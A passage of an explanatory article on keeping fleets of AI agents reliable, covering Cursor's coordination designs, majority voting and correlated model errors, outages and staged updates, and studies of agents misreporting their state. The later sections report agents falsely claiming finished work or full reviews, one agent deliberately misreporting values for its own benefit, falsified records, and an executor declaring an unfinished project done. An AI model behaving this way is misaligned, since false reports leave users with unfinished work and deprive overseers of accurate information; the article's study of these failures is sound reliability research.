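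With this arrangement, 20 agents had the throughput of one to three. Leases would have freed the abandoned locks but would not have removed the queue. If every agent needs the same lock for a third of its working time, a fleet of any size can do at most three agents' work.

Cursor next replaced the locks with optimistic concurrency control. Agents could read the file at any time, but the system rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still made small, safe changes and avoided difficult tasks, and no agent took responsibility for the whole project. Work continued for long periods without progress.

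The third design separated the roles. A planner set out the approach and deliverables, an executor took charge of the plan and gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether another round was needed. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round lasted as long as its slowest worker. Because the planner did all its planning at the start, the fleet was also slow to respond to problems workers found.

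Cursor then let one executor plan and assign work continuously, and later dropped the judge as well. The executor began to pause at random, stop other agents, write code itself, and claim the project was finished when it was not. Lin thinks it had too many duties: planning, exploring, researching, assigning tasks, checking on workers, reviewing code, editing code, merging results and deciding when to stop. An agent that can take any role may still do badly if it has to take them all at once.

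In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole job and writes no code. It can give part of the job to a sub-planner, which can divide that part again. Workers take individual tasks, work on their own copies of the code, and do not communicate with one another. When a worker finishes, it sends the planner a single handoff with its results, concerns and any departures from the instructions. The fleet ran for a week without human intervention and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour.

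Workers are easy to replace in this design because the planner does not know which worker has taken a task, and a worker needs to know little beyond the task itself. Planners are harder to replace, for the same reasons as any coordinator. Lin lists withstanding failed agents as one of the design's principles but does not report how often agents failed or how well others recovered their work. The agents' problems were also not independent, because all the agents in a run shared one large machine. When hundreds of them compiled code at once, its disk slowed the whole fleet.

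Cursor dropped another specialised role, an integrator that checked and merged all the work. Hundreds of workers had to wait for this one agent, although they could usually resolve conflicts themselves. The company also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors. Under that rule, one typing mistake could halt the fleet while many agents tried to fix it and overwrote one another's changes. Cursor accepted a small, steady rate of errors, and Lin recommends a final pass to clean up the code before release. Some broken code is then normal, so a monitor that treats every failed test as an emergency would recreate the original problem.

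Cursor is describing its own product, and its experiments had no controls. While changing the design, it also switched from Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and rewrote the instructions. Separating the roles probably helped, but the accounts cannot show how much of the improvement it caused.

### Different models for planning and work

Cursor also stopped using one model for every role. Lin found that GPT-5.2 planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, even though OpenAI had trained the Codex model specifically for coding. Lin later compared several combinations of models in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, and acknowledged in the same post that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

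For the comparison, the fleet had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. It had no access to the original code, the tests or the internet. Cursor measured progress with a collection of millions of database queries that the agents did not know about. With the newest harness, all four combinations of models passed between 73% and 85% of the tests after four hours, and all eventually passed 100%. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* lists what each one cost:

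| Planners | Workers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

The workers account for almost all the difference between the cheapest run and the most expensive. They cost $411 in the Opus run and $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run, while the planners cost roughly $900 and $1,200. The savings came from cheap workers rather than from mixing models, since the fleet that used Grok throughout cost less than the mixed fleet with Fable as planner. Fable used fewer tokens (the units in which providers charge for text) for planning than Opus did, but its workers used several times as many as the workers in the Opus run.

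Changing the harness affected the scores more than changing the models. With the old harness, the same combinations passed between 11% and 77% of the tests after four hours. The Grok run with the old harness produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it, and 1,173 agents had collided over a single file. The run with the new harness produced fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

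Part of the trouble was that planners unaware of each other designed the same component twice. The old Grok run split the program into 54 packages, three of them for SQL, whereas the new run settled on nine. In the new harness, each planner must ensure that no question is decided in two parts of the job, and planners record their decisions in shared documents. When changes conflict, a neutral agent resolves the conflict. Unlike the old integrator, it is involved only then, so other work does not have to wait for it.

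This comparison is more careful than Cursor's earlier reports, but it does not isolate the effect of a uniform fleet. Lin reports only one run for each combination on each harness, and no graded run used Opus or Fable for both roles. Cursor ran those two models on their own but graded those runs only informally. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because Composer is its own model and SpaceX, which develops Grok, bought the company behind Cursor.

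Cursor also did not test what happens when a planner fails in a mixed fleet. A spare worker running Composer might be a poor replacement for an Opus planner, so an operator who mixes models should keep spare capacity for the stronger one. This need not cost much, because workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run and usually more than 90%, which suggests that a fleet needs few planners at a time.

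### Flat structures and lost messages

Cursor's fleet of equals made little progress, yet the October 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues found that a flat structure coped far better with faults than the alternatives. They gave groups of agents 100 tasks, including website administration and software repair, and interfered with their messages. All members of a group used the same one of three models, and each group had one of three structures:

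- **Sequential:** a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision.
- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor instructs the worker, then checks the evidence and makes the decision itself.
- **Flat:** the sequential chain stays in place, but the worker also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent.

When messages were faulty, the flat groups completed 53.0% of their tasks, the sequential groups 3.3% and the hierarchical groups 3.2%. In 1,408 cases matched across all structures and models, switching to the flat structure recovered 19.3–27.0% of the failures, depending on the comparison, while switching models recovered only 0.2–4.5%. Each model switch replaced the model for the whole group, so these results do not show how a group with mixed models would perform.

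The flat structure helped almost only when the fault affected the worker's evidence on its way to the verifier. When that message was lost, the direct copy raised the success rate by 66.5 percentage points over the sequential structure. When the fault came before the worker had produced its evidence, the structures differed by less than 0.7 points. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment affected the evidence message, so the 53.0% is a poor guide to how a flat fleet would perform in ordinary use, where faults may occur anywhere.

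A group can also recover lost information by looking for it again. In 110 website-administration runs with one of the models, Zhou and colleagues removed a result that a worker in a sequential or hierarchical group was waiting for. The worker later obtained another table of results from the website in 82 of the runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

The extra path did much less to reduce silent failures, which raise no alarm. These occurred in 17.6% of runs with the sequential structure and 16.6% with the flat one. Because the flat groups had fewer failures of other kinds, more than half of their failures were silent. The remedy also has to suit the fault. In a separate test with 106 failures, resending messages and suppressing duplicates recovered 67.9%, checking the evidence and fetching it again recovered the other 32.1%, and neither method recovered any failure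 that the other could.

An earlier study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), ranked the structures differently. The researchers made one agent in each group produce errors. Average scores fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in linear ones. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models, and tested only two existing systems of each type, so other differences between the systems may have affected the result.

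The two studies also use "hierarchical" differently. Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage to a higher-level agent that saw several agents' answers to the same question, whereas the supervisor in the newer study received evidence from only one worker. In both studies, the more robust group was the one whose deciding agent had a second source of information, whatever its structure was called.

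"Flat" is similarly ambiguous. In Cursor's first design, it meant that all the agents had equal authority and none was responsible for the whole project. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, it meant only that the evidence had an additional route, while the planner, worker, verifier and deciding agent kept separate roles. A second copy of a message can protect an existing result, but it can't make an agent take on a difficult task, notice that a task is missing from the list, or settle a dispute between two designs. These problems matter more in a project that lasts for weeks than in a short task with a fixed question.

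A fleet can therefore make one agent responsible for each part of a job and still let several agents read the results. Cursor's final design partly does this, since workers submit their code to a shared repository. If a worker's handoff were lost after the worker had submitted its changes, the code would survive, but any concerns that appeared only in the handoff would be lost. Storing the handoff beside the code would preserve them.

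The second route must also survive the fault that blocks the first. Zhou and colleagues tested the flat structure with repeated faults, and it succeeded in all 18 runs when its direct path was intact but in none when the same fault affected every path. If a fleet sends both copies through the same message service, the second copy doesn't help when that service fails.

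## Repeating work, voting and the errors identical agents share

A second copy of the work, like a second copy of a message, helps only if it does not fail along with the first. Operators can duplicate work with spares or replicas. A spare waits until an agent fails and then takes over its task. A replica does the same task as another agent at the same time, and the harness chooses between their results.

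A spare costs little because the harness can start it only when needed, so the only added expense is the handover and redoing the lost work. But the harness has to detect the failure first, so a spare does not protect against a wrong answer that looks right. Replicas work on the same task at the same time, so if one crashes, the others continue without delay. A disagreement between two replicas can also reveal a mistake, and with three or more, the majority can overrule it. However, running five replicas costs about five times as much as running one agent.

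Five replicas could pay the same invoice five times, so they should only propose the payment and leave the harness to make it once. Voting also requires answers that can be compared. Replicas can vote on the total of an invoice, but if each one writes a program, the programs will all differ and there will be no matching answers to count.

### Majority voting

Suppose five identical agents each give a wrong answer on 5% of tasks, and the harness takes the majority answer. If wrong answers always match, as they must on a yes-or-no question, the vote fails when three or more agents err. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is

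10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

Now suppose two of the five percentage points come from tasks that every agent gets wrong, perhaps because the model learned an outdated tax rule. On the remaining 98% of tasks, each agent errs independently about 3.1% of the time. The vote fails on about 2.03% of tasks, and almost all failures come from the shared errors.

| Agents voting | Wrong answers if errors are independent | Wrong answers if 2% of tasks defeat every agent |
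|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 2.27% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 2.03% |
| 13 | 0.0001% | 2.00% |

Three agents bring most of the available benefit in the right-hand column, and no number of copies can reduce the error rate below 2%.

### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent*, a January 2026 paper from Lyzr, describes a system designed to meet a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities. A planning model splits a job into small actions that each have one correct answer. The system runs every action five times in parallel, using the small models GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash. It then groups answers with similar meanings, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same vote. If the largest group holds at least 60% of the answers, a language model picks the best answer from it. Otherwise, the system adds four agents at a time, up to a total of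 13.

The researchers report results for processing financial documents, routing customer requests and analysing contracts. A single GPT-4o-mini agent erred on 5% of actions, five agents on 0.11%, and the version that could grow to 13 agents on 0.00034% (3.4 per million). About 11% of actions needed extra agents, which added roughly 18% to the cost. Running five agents in parallel took about 47% longer than running one because the harness had to wait for the slowest. The researchers claim that the system costs 80% less than an expensive reasoning model.

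The error rates appear to be calculated rather than measured. An appendix derives them from the formula for independent errors, and the paper does not state how many tasks the researchers tested. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than 3.4 per million, they would have needed about 880,000 actions without a mistake. The reported rates also differ from the formula's results. For agents with a 5% error rate, the formula gives about 33 errors per million with nine voters and about one per million with 13, but the paper reports 80 and 3.4.

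The 13-agent figure also assumes that all 13 vote, but the harness normally stops at five if they agree. Even if their errors were independent, four or more of the first five agents would err on about 30 actions in a million. If their wrong answers matched, the harness would accept the result without calling more agents.

The amount of disagreement is another reason for doubt. If five agents erred independently on 5% of actions, two or more would err on only about 2.3% of them, well below the 11% that the researchers call contested. Some actions may have been much harder or more ambiguous than others, which would mean that the agents' errors tended to fall on the same actions. Alternatively, the software may have put equivalent answers into different groups.

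The researchers do consider shared errors. They use the correlation ρ, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when all the agents err together. If P is the error rate of a vote among independent agents and p is the error rate of one agent, their formula for correlated agents is

(1 − ρ) × P + ρ × p.

They report a correlation of about 0.08 between different model families. With p at 5%, the formula gives an error rate of about 0.4%, or 4,000 per million, more than a thousand times the rate they claim. They also say the design can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but solving their formula for 3.4 errors per million with 13 agents gives a maximum correlation of about 0.00005.

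Treating wrong answers as crash faults makes this dependence easier to miss. A group of five could survive four real crashes, but it can outvote only two wrong answers. The paper's rule of 2f + 1 agents for f faults accounts for this, and it is enough here because the harness counts the votes. However, f is the number of agents that fail on the same task, and a shared error can make all five fail.

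### Choosing the number of agents during a run

Five replicas may be wasteful for an easy task and too few for one that depends on unreliable connections. Li and Du (2026), in *HACO*, describe a program that decides how many agents to activate each time a role has work to do. Each candidate is an agent with a particular model and location. The program records the quality of its past answers, as scored by a language model, and how often the agent or its connection fails. From this record, it makes a cautious estimate R of the candidate's chance of success. It then adds candidates until the estimated chance that at least one will succeed,

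1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) … (1 − Rₖ),

reaches a target, normally 90%. If R is 0.7 for every candidate, two are enough. If it is 0.5, the program needs four. A candidate without a record has an R of at most about 0.3, so the program starts by running all six candidates in a typical pool and uses fewer as it learns.

HACO ranks the candidates before they start and returns the result of the highest-ranked one that finishes successfully, rather than taking a vote. The ranking uses a more optimistic estimate so that promising newcomers get a chance. This method protects mainly against crashes and lost connections. If the highest-ranked agent finishes with a plausible wrong answer, HACO will return it even if every other agent was right.

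Li and Du tested HACO on agents that planned, wrote, debugged and cleaned up data-analysis code. Each role had six candidates, two each from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. They simulated network delays and made candidates fail at set rates. They compared HACO with two other methods. One chose the candidate with the best record, and the other ran all six and had a language model choose the best output.

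| Test | Method | Score | Tokens per task | Time per task | Steps where every agent failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing charts | One agent | 47.8 | 32,000 | 53 seconds | 9.4% |
| Drawing charts | All six | 42.8 | 306,000 | 206 seconds | 0% |
| Drawing charts | HACO | 58.9 | 65,000 | 24 seconds | 0.2% |
| Data science | One agent | 41.8 | 99,000 | 107 seconds | 11.1% |
| Data science | All six | 41.1 | 712,000 | 423 seconds | 0.1% |
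| Data science | HACO | 42.4 | 394,000 | 126 seconds | 0.4% |

HACO nearly eliminated the steps in which every agent failed, but this did not always improve the results much. In the data-science test, it used four times as many tokens as a single agent for a gain of 0.6 points. In a third test, on questions about data files, a setup with one GPT-4o-mini agent per role in a fixed location got as many questions fully correct as HACO did and used about 40% as many tokens. In both tests in the table, running all six agents scored lower than running one, probably because the model judging the outputs often chose badly.

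The calculation behind HACO also requires failures to be independent, as Li and Du acknowledge. If two candidates each succeed 70% of the time and a shared outage accounts for five percentage points of each one's 30% failure rate, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%, not the 91% that the formula gives. The main tests mostly met this condition because the researchers set a separate failure rate for each candidate.

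In another test, one of three simulated zones lost all its connections partway through. The method that relied on one agent kept choosing candidates there, and the share of steps that failed completely rose by 72.8 percentage points. HACO moved most of its work to the other zones and stayed reliable, which a fleet with all its agents in one zone could not have done.

### What ten copies are worth

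Statisticians can express shared errors as an effective number of independent agents. If N independent estimates each have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/N. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, the same as for a group of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand agents are worth no more than two.

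*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, June 2026) applied this measure to agents that bet on the answers to questions. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B took turns. Each saw the current prices of two possible answers and could buy shares in one of them. Agents that had bet correctly had more money for later questions, so the market should have given more weight to the better forecasters.

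The ten-agent market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent working alone. The margins of error were 5.2 and 1.7 percentage points, so the difference is too small to show that the market was worse, but there is no sign that the extra agents helped. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents all scored between 66.0% and 69.6%.

Begin and colleagues then measured the correlation of errors in separate runs of four small models. The correlation between copies of the same model averaged 0.679, ranging from 0.588 for Llama to 0.833 for Mistral. At that average, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent agents. The correlation between different models was 0.396, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent ones.

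Copies can share errors even though each one generates its answer separately, because the same questions are hard for all of them. Voting makes the model's usual answer more consistent, which helps only where that answer is correct. Suppose a model answers 60 easy questions correctly 90% of the time and 40 misleading ones correctly 30% of the time. One agent averages 66%. A vote among five also averages 66%, because the gain on the easy questions cancels the loss on the misleading ones. A very large group gets almost all the easy questions right and almost all the misleading ones wrong, so it scores about 60%.

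The effective number summarizes how correlated the agents' errors are, and is not an error rate. In the earlier example with 2% shared errors, the correlation is about 0.39, so the five agents are equivalent by this measure to about two independent ones. Their vote still reduces the error rate from 5% to 2.03%, although two independent agents would have no majority when they disagreed.

The study probably overstates the problem for many kinds of work. Its questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and different models may learn the same misconceptions from similar text. Each question had only two options, so any two wrong answers matched, while wrong answers to an open question may differ. Each trial had only 50 questions, and most of the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

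Begin and colleagues traced part of the correlation to a common training step, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the one that people or another model preferred. This step raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a version with 70 billion. It also raised the larger version's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1%, so an operator would not want to avoid it even given the choice.

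Changing the prompts is easier for an operator than using different models. When the researchers told ten copies to take different approaches, such as that of a sceptic or a subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no sign of a loss in accuracy. That is close to the result for different models, and the agents remain interchangeable. Making the models' choice of words more random also reduced the correlation, but accuracy fell to 61.9% at the highest setting tested.

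### Whether different models solve the problem

Doubts about whether copies fail independently long predate language models. Engineers had hoped that programs written separately to the same specification would fail on different inputs, so voting would remove most errors. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran each version on a million randomly generated cases.

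Every version was correct on more than 99% of the cases, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently. Later analysis of the programs showed that some programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that affected the same difficult inputs. Voting could still correct many errors, but far fewer than if the failures had been independent.

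Language models from different companies may be even less independent than those programs, because the companies train them on overlapping text and often with similar methods. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on ten groups of benchmark questions. They compared 703 pairs drawn from 38 models and adjusted for the agreement expected by chance. On their scale, 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 is the maximum.

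They also looked for a way to predict which pairs of models would share errors. They collected each model's answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of answers with ordinary file-compression software. Two answers that follow similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. The researchers removed the part of this effect due to how often each character appeared and used the rest to measure how differently the models produced text.

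The pairs that differed least on this measure scored 0.167 for shared errors, and those that differed most scored 0.086. Choosing more distinct models might therefore halve the excess agreement on wrong answers, but would not remove it. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not help with this choice, since the shared-error score was nearly the same for the most similar pairs (0.141) and the least similar (0.139).

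The association held in all ten groups of questions after the researchers controlled for the models' ability and the similarity in meaning. However, it was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.216. Tieman and Markou did not build voting groups from the pairs, so it is not yet clear whether choosing models this way would improve a vote.

Letting agents discuss their answers can reduce whatever diversity they have. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026), Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues studied groups of agents that wrote code, screened job applicants and reviewed scientific papers over five rounds. In the coding groups, one agent wrote a program, four reviewers scored its security, efficiency, correctness and readability, and the writer revised it using their comments. The variance of the agents' scores fell by at least half in most groups across the three tasks.

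Reviewers should agree more as the code improves, so agreement is not necessarily a bad sign. The overall rate of security flaws did fall by up to half, but certain flaws became more common in the code that the reviewers approved. One kind let an attacker redirect a user to another website, and another let an attacker write false entries in a log. Different models missed many of the same kinds of flaw.

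Ganesh and colleagues tried two remedies, running every group ten times with different random choices and mixing models from different developers. The scores and the wording of the code varied between runs, but the same kinds of flaw persisted, and mixing models did not prevent them either. The result does not rule out a benefit from voting among different models, because these agents saw one another's comments. It suggests that a fleet should collect votes before the agents discuss the task.

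In the job-screening test, the researchers instructed one agent to favour certain ethnic groups or genders for two rounds, and then removed the instruction. By then the bias had spread to the other agents, and it remained in their later scores. So if a harness replaces a biased agent but leaves its comments in the others' histories, the group may continue to make biased decisions.

### Outages, prompts and updates

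Identical agents can also fail together because of something outside the model. If they share an account with a provider, for example, they all stop when its access key expires. Physical damage can have a similar effect over a wider area. Li and Du cite damage to undersea cables in the Red Sea and a thermal incident that affected several services in Microsoft's West Europe cloud region.

An operator can prepare for such an outage without mixing models. Many providers offer the same model in several regions, and some models are available through more than one cloud company, so a replacement can be identical to the agent it replaces. The operator has to check that the locations are separate. Google's global service, for example, does not let customers see which region processed a request, while Amazon's Bedrock records it. The second location also needs enough capacity for the whole fleet at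 a time when many other customers may be moving there too.

A faulty prompt is harder to guard against because nothing stops working. If the shared instructions say that all prices in a file are in dollars when some are in pounds, five agents will probably return the same wrong total. The vote is then unanimous, which looks like the strongest possible evidence. Mixing different models would not help, because they would very likely follow the same instruction. The harness needs to give at least one checking agent the customer's original request and files rather than the coordinator's version of them.

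A bad update can affect every agent within minutes if the operator installs it everywhere at once. In a staged update, the operator first gives the new version to a few agents and compares their work with the rest. An update that crashes every agent is obvious immediately, but a small loss of quality takes longer to detect. Suppose ten agents in a fleet of 200 receive the update, and each completes three tasks an hour. If the update raises the error rate from 5% to 10%, the operator needs about 430 tasks from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard statistical test, which would take the ten agents about 14 hours. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take about 8,100 tasks, or 11 days. In both cases, somebody has to know which answers are wrong.

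Staging can also miss problems that appear only at full scale. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's services were down for several hours after engineers installed new monitoring software that overloaded the systems managing the company's servers. According to OpenAI's report on the outage, earlier tests missed the fault because it affected only large groups of servers. Stored network addresses then hid the damage long enough for the rollout to continue.

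During a staged update, the fleet runs two versions, so its agents are not fully identical. Agents on the old version must be able to read handoffs from the new one, or the operator cannot reverse the update without losing work. The operator should also pin the exact model version where the provider allows it, because otherwise a change by the provider could reach every agent at once.

### Checks and mixed models

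Remedies for errors in the model itself affect interchangeability more, except for deterministic checks. A deterministic check is ordinary software that applies a fixed rule, such as confirming that an invoice's lines add up to its total. It does not share the model's errors, and it works equally well whichever agent did the task. In the example with 2% shared errors, a check that caught half of all wrong answers would reduce the error rate after voting from 2.03% to about 1%, which adding more copies could not do.

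In their coding experiment, Ganesh and colleagues found security flaws, even in code that the reviewing agents had approved, by using CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of weakness. Such checks catch only mistakes that somebody has described in advance. If the model that wrote the code also writes the tests, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

Mixing models is more useful when no fixed rule can identify the right answer, and it can improve a vote even if some of the models are weaker. Suppose replacing some of five identical agents with other models raises the average individual error rate from 5% to 8% but reduces shared errors from 2% of tasks to 1%. If the other errors remain independent, the vote fails on about 1.3% of tasks, down from 2.03%. If shared errors fell by less, the weaker models could cancel the benefit.

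When a voting group mixes models, its agents can no longer replace one another freely. A spare that can do a failed agent's job may still be the wrong choice if it runs on the same model as the remaining voters. For example, if a harness replaces the only Gemini agent in a group with another copy of Claude, the group still has five votes but one fewer model. The harness therefore has to record the required model as part of the voting role and keep spares for each model.

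Few fleets need a mixed vote on every task. An operator can use identical agents for most tasks and hold a mixed vote only on decisions that are hard to reverse, such as large payments or changes to security settings. If 5% of tasks go to five voters and the rest to one agent, the number of agent runs rises by only 20%. Disagreement among the voters can then help the operator choose which decisions people should review. In one case in *The Six Sigma Agent*, a split vote over the severity of a security problem led to a human review. Errors that every voter shares cause no disagreement, so people should also check a random sample of the unanimous decisions.

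## Agents that misreport their state

A vote can expose a wrong answer because the harness has several answers to compare. Most other decisions in a fleet rely on one agent's report. For example, when an agent reports that it has finished a task, the harness closes the task and gives the agent another. False reports can cause the harness to leave a role with an agent that isn't filling it, or to reassign a role that an agent is still filling.

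| Report | What is actually true | What the fleet does wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| "I am running" | The heartbeat continues, but the work has stopped | Leaves the role with an agent that is not filling it |
| "I am making progress" | The agent is stuck | Renews the lease and sends no replacement |
| "I have finished" | Part of the work is missing | Closes the task and starts other work that depends on it |
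| "I can do this" | The agent lacks a tool, a permission or the skill | Passes over agents that could fill the role |
| "I am busy" | The agent is idle | Overloads other agents or starts copies it does not need |
| "Agent 12 has failed" | Agent 12 is working normally | Takes away agent 12's role and permissions |

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) proposes a common format for agents' status reports. According to the paper, 50 agents form 1,225 pairs in which one agent may be waiting for the other. A fleet of 200 forms 19,900 pairs. A common format lets the harness collect every agent's state in one place, but agents can still misreport their state.

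Agents also report less progress than they have made. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents handle requests from a simulated telecom customer and end each message with a tag for the stage they had reached. A program compared the tags with the state of the simulated system. Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of tasks usually left the tag out. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named the right stage at least 87% of the time before they acted and after they finished, but at most 11.5% of the time mid-task. Among the five models that were least accurate mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong mid-task tags were for a stage that comes before the agent changes anything. A replacement agent that trusted such a tag over the harness's list of completed actions might repeat a payment.

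GPT-6 Astra had the opposite weakness. Its mid-task tags were all correct once the researchers removed formatting that their program could not read, but only 48% of its tags after completion were correct, and the rest named an earlier stage. Some of these tasks ended with a transfer to a human, which the model may not have treated as completion. A harness that relied on its tags would leave finished tasks open and might assign them again.

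### Error, outdated information, deception and impersonation

When an agent reports that a fix is live and it is not, the agent may have misread a test result, or another agent may have reversed the fix after it went live. The agent may instead have known that the fix had failed and reported success anyway, or a different agent may have sent the message under its name.

The harness can recognise outdated information if each report states which version of the work it describes. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that reported a new fix as "already on that PR", although the project had merged that pull request (a set of changes submitted for review) more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix. Another agent reported its fix as "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version.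 Comparing version numbers would have exposed both errors. The harness can also detect impersonation if every agent has its own credentials.

An honest error is hard to tell from a deliberate falsehood because the message can be identical. *Why Do Models Task Game* asks whether models that falsely claim to have finished a task are trying to look successful or making mistakes while trying to do what the user wants. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoid this question by counting any claim that the agent's own record contradicts, whatever the cause.

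An agent's errors may be deliberate if they benefit that agent. In a simulated game described in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent knew what each target was worth and reported the values to a second agent, which then chose among the targets. The first agent misreported some values in every run, and 56% of them on average. It usually changed a 1 to a 2 or a 2 to a 1. The second agent chose the overvalued targets, which left better ones for the first. Such convenient errors are hard to explain as accidents, but they do not prove intent.

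If an agent reports an unfinished task as done, the task still has to be finished, whatever caused the false report. The cause matters more for later decisions. If the agent misread a test, a clearer test may be enough. If it lied, the operator should recheck its other reports and, because the agents are identical, look for the same behaviour in the rest of the fleet.

Agents have also deliberately falsified records. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face that found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. An agent might also give a false report to protect another agent, so the harness should not rely on one agent's report of another's work.

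### How often agents claim work they have not done

Smyth and colleagues asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as a company's billing code or a set of mathematical proofs. Every collection was small enough for the model to read in full. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it, and compared the record of opened files with the agent's final report. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened.

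| Model | Runs that missed at least one file | Of those, falsely claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
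| All 12 models | 67.9% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for runs that had opened every file. The researchers designed the file collections to demand a thorough review, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for easier work.

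In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts. Subagents generally made the reviews more complete. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the main agent did not disclose the gap in 83–100% of cases, depending on the model.

Other independent studies use different denominators, and their rates are not directly comparable:

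- Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. A report could contain such a claim even if the main task had succeeded.
- Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 real coding sessions. Agents had misreported their work in 22.6% of the 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to something. This is a share of objections, not of sessions. The share grew over time, although problems as a whole became less frequent.
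- Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 1,730 failed customer-service runs by eight families of models. The agent claimed success in 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but in only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result.
- Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models files to read but disabled the tool for reading them. The share of runs in which the agent did not report the failure ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. These are older models, and the tasks were impossible by design.

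A fleet's operator needs to know what share of the tasks marked as finished are unfinished. Advani's figures allow a rough estimate. His collection had 8,146 successful runs and 616 failed runs in which the agent claimed success. If every successful agent also reported success, about 7% of the success claims were false.

Developers publish their own measurements in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. According to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's card for Fable 5 lists a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In the independent test by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of 100 runs. Both figures could be correct because the tasks differ, but an operator should not assume that the low rate applies to every kind of work.

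According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 886 sessions of internal use and found that Mythos 5 sometimes skipped checks that took almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. They also quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A coordinator that does this can pass a worker's false report to users as its own claim.

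Training may encourage false claims by rewarding work that only looks complete. OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in the tests by Smyth and colleagues. This result does not show that the training had no effect, because the tests included no version without it for comparison.

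### What a check catches and what it costs

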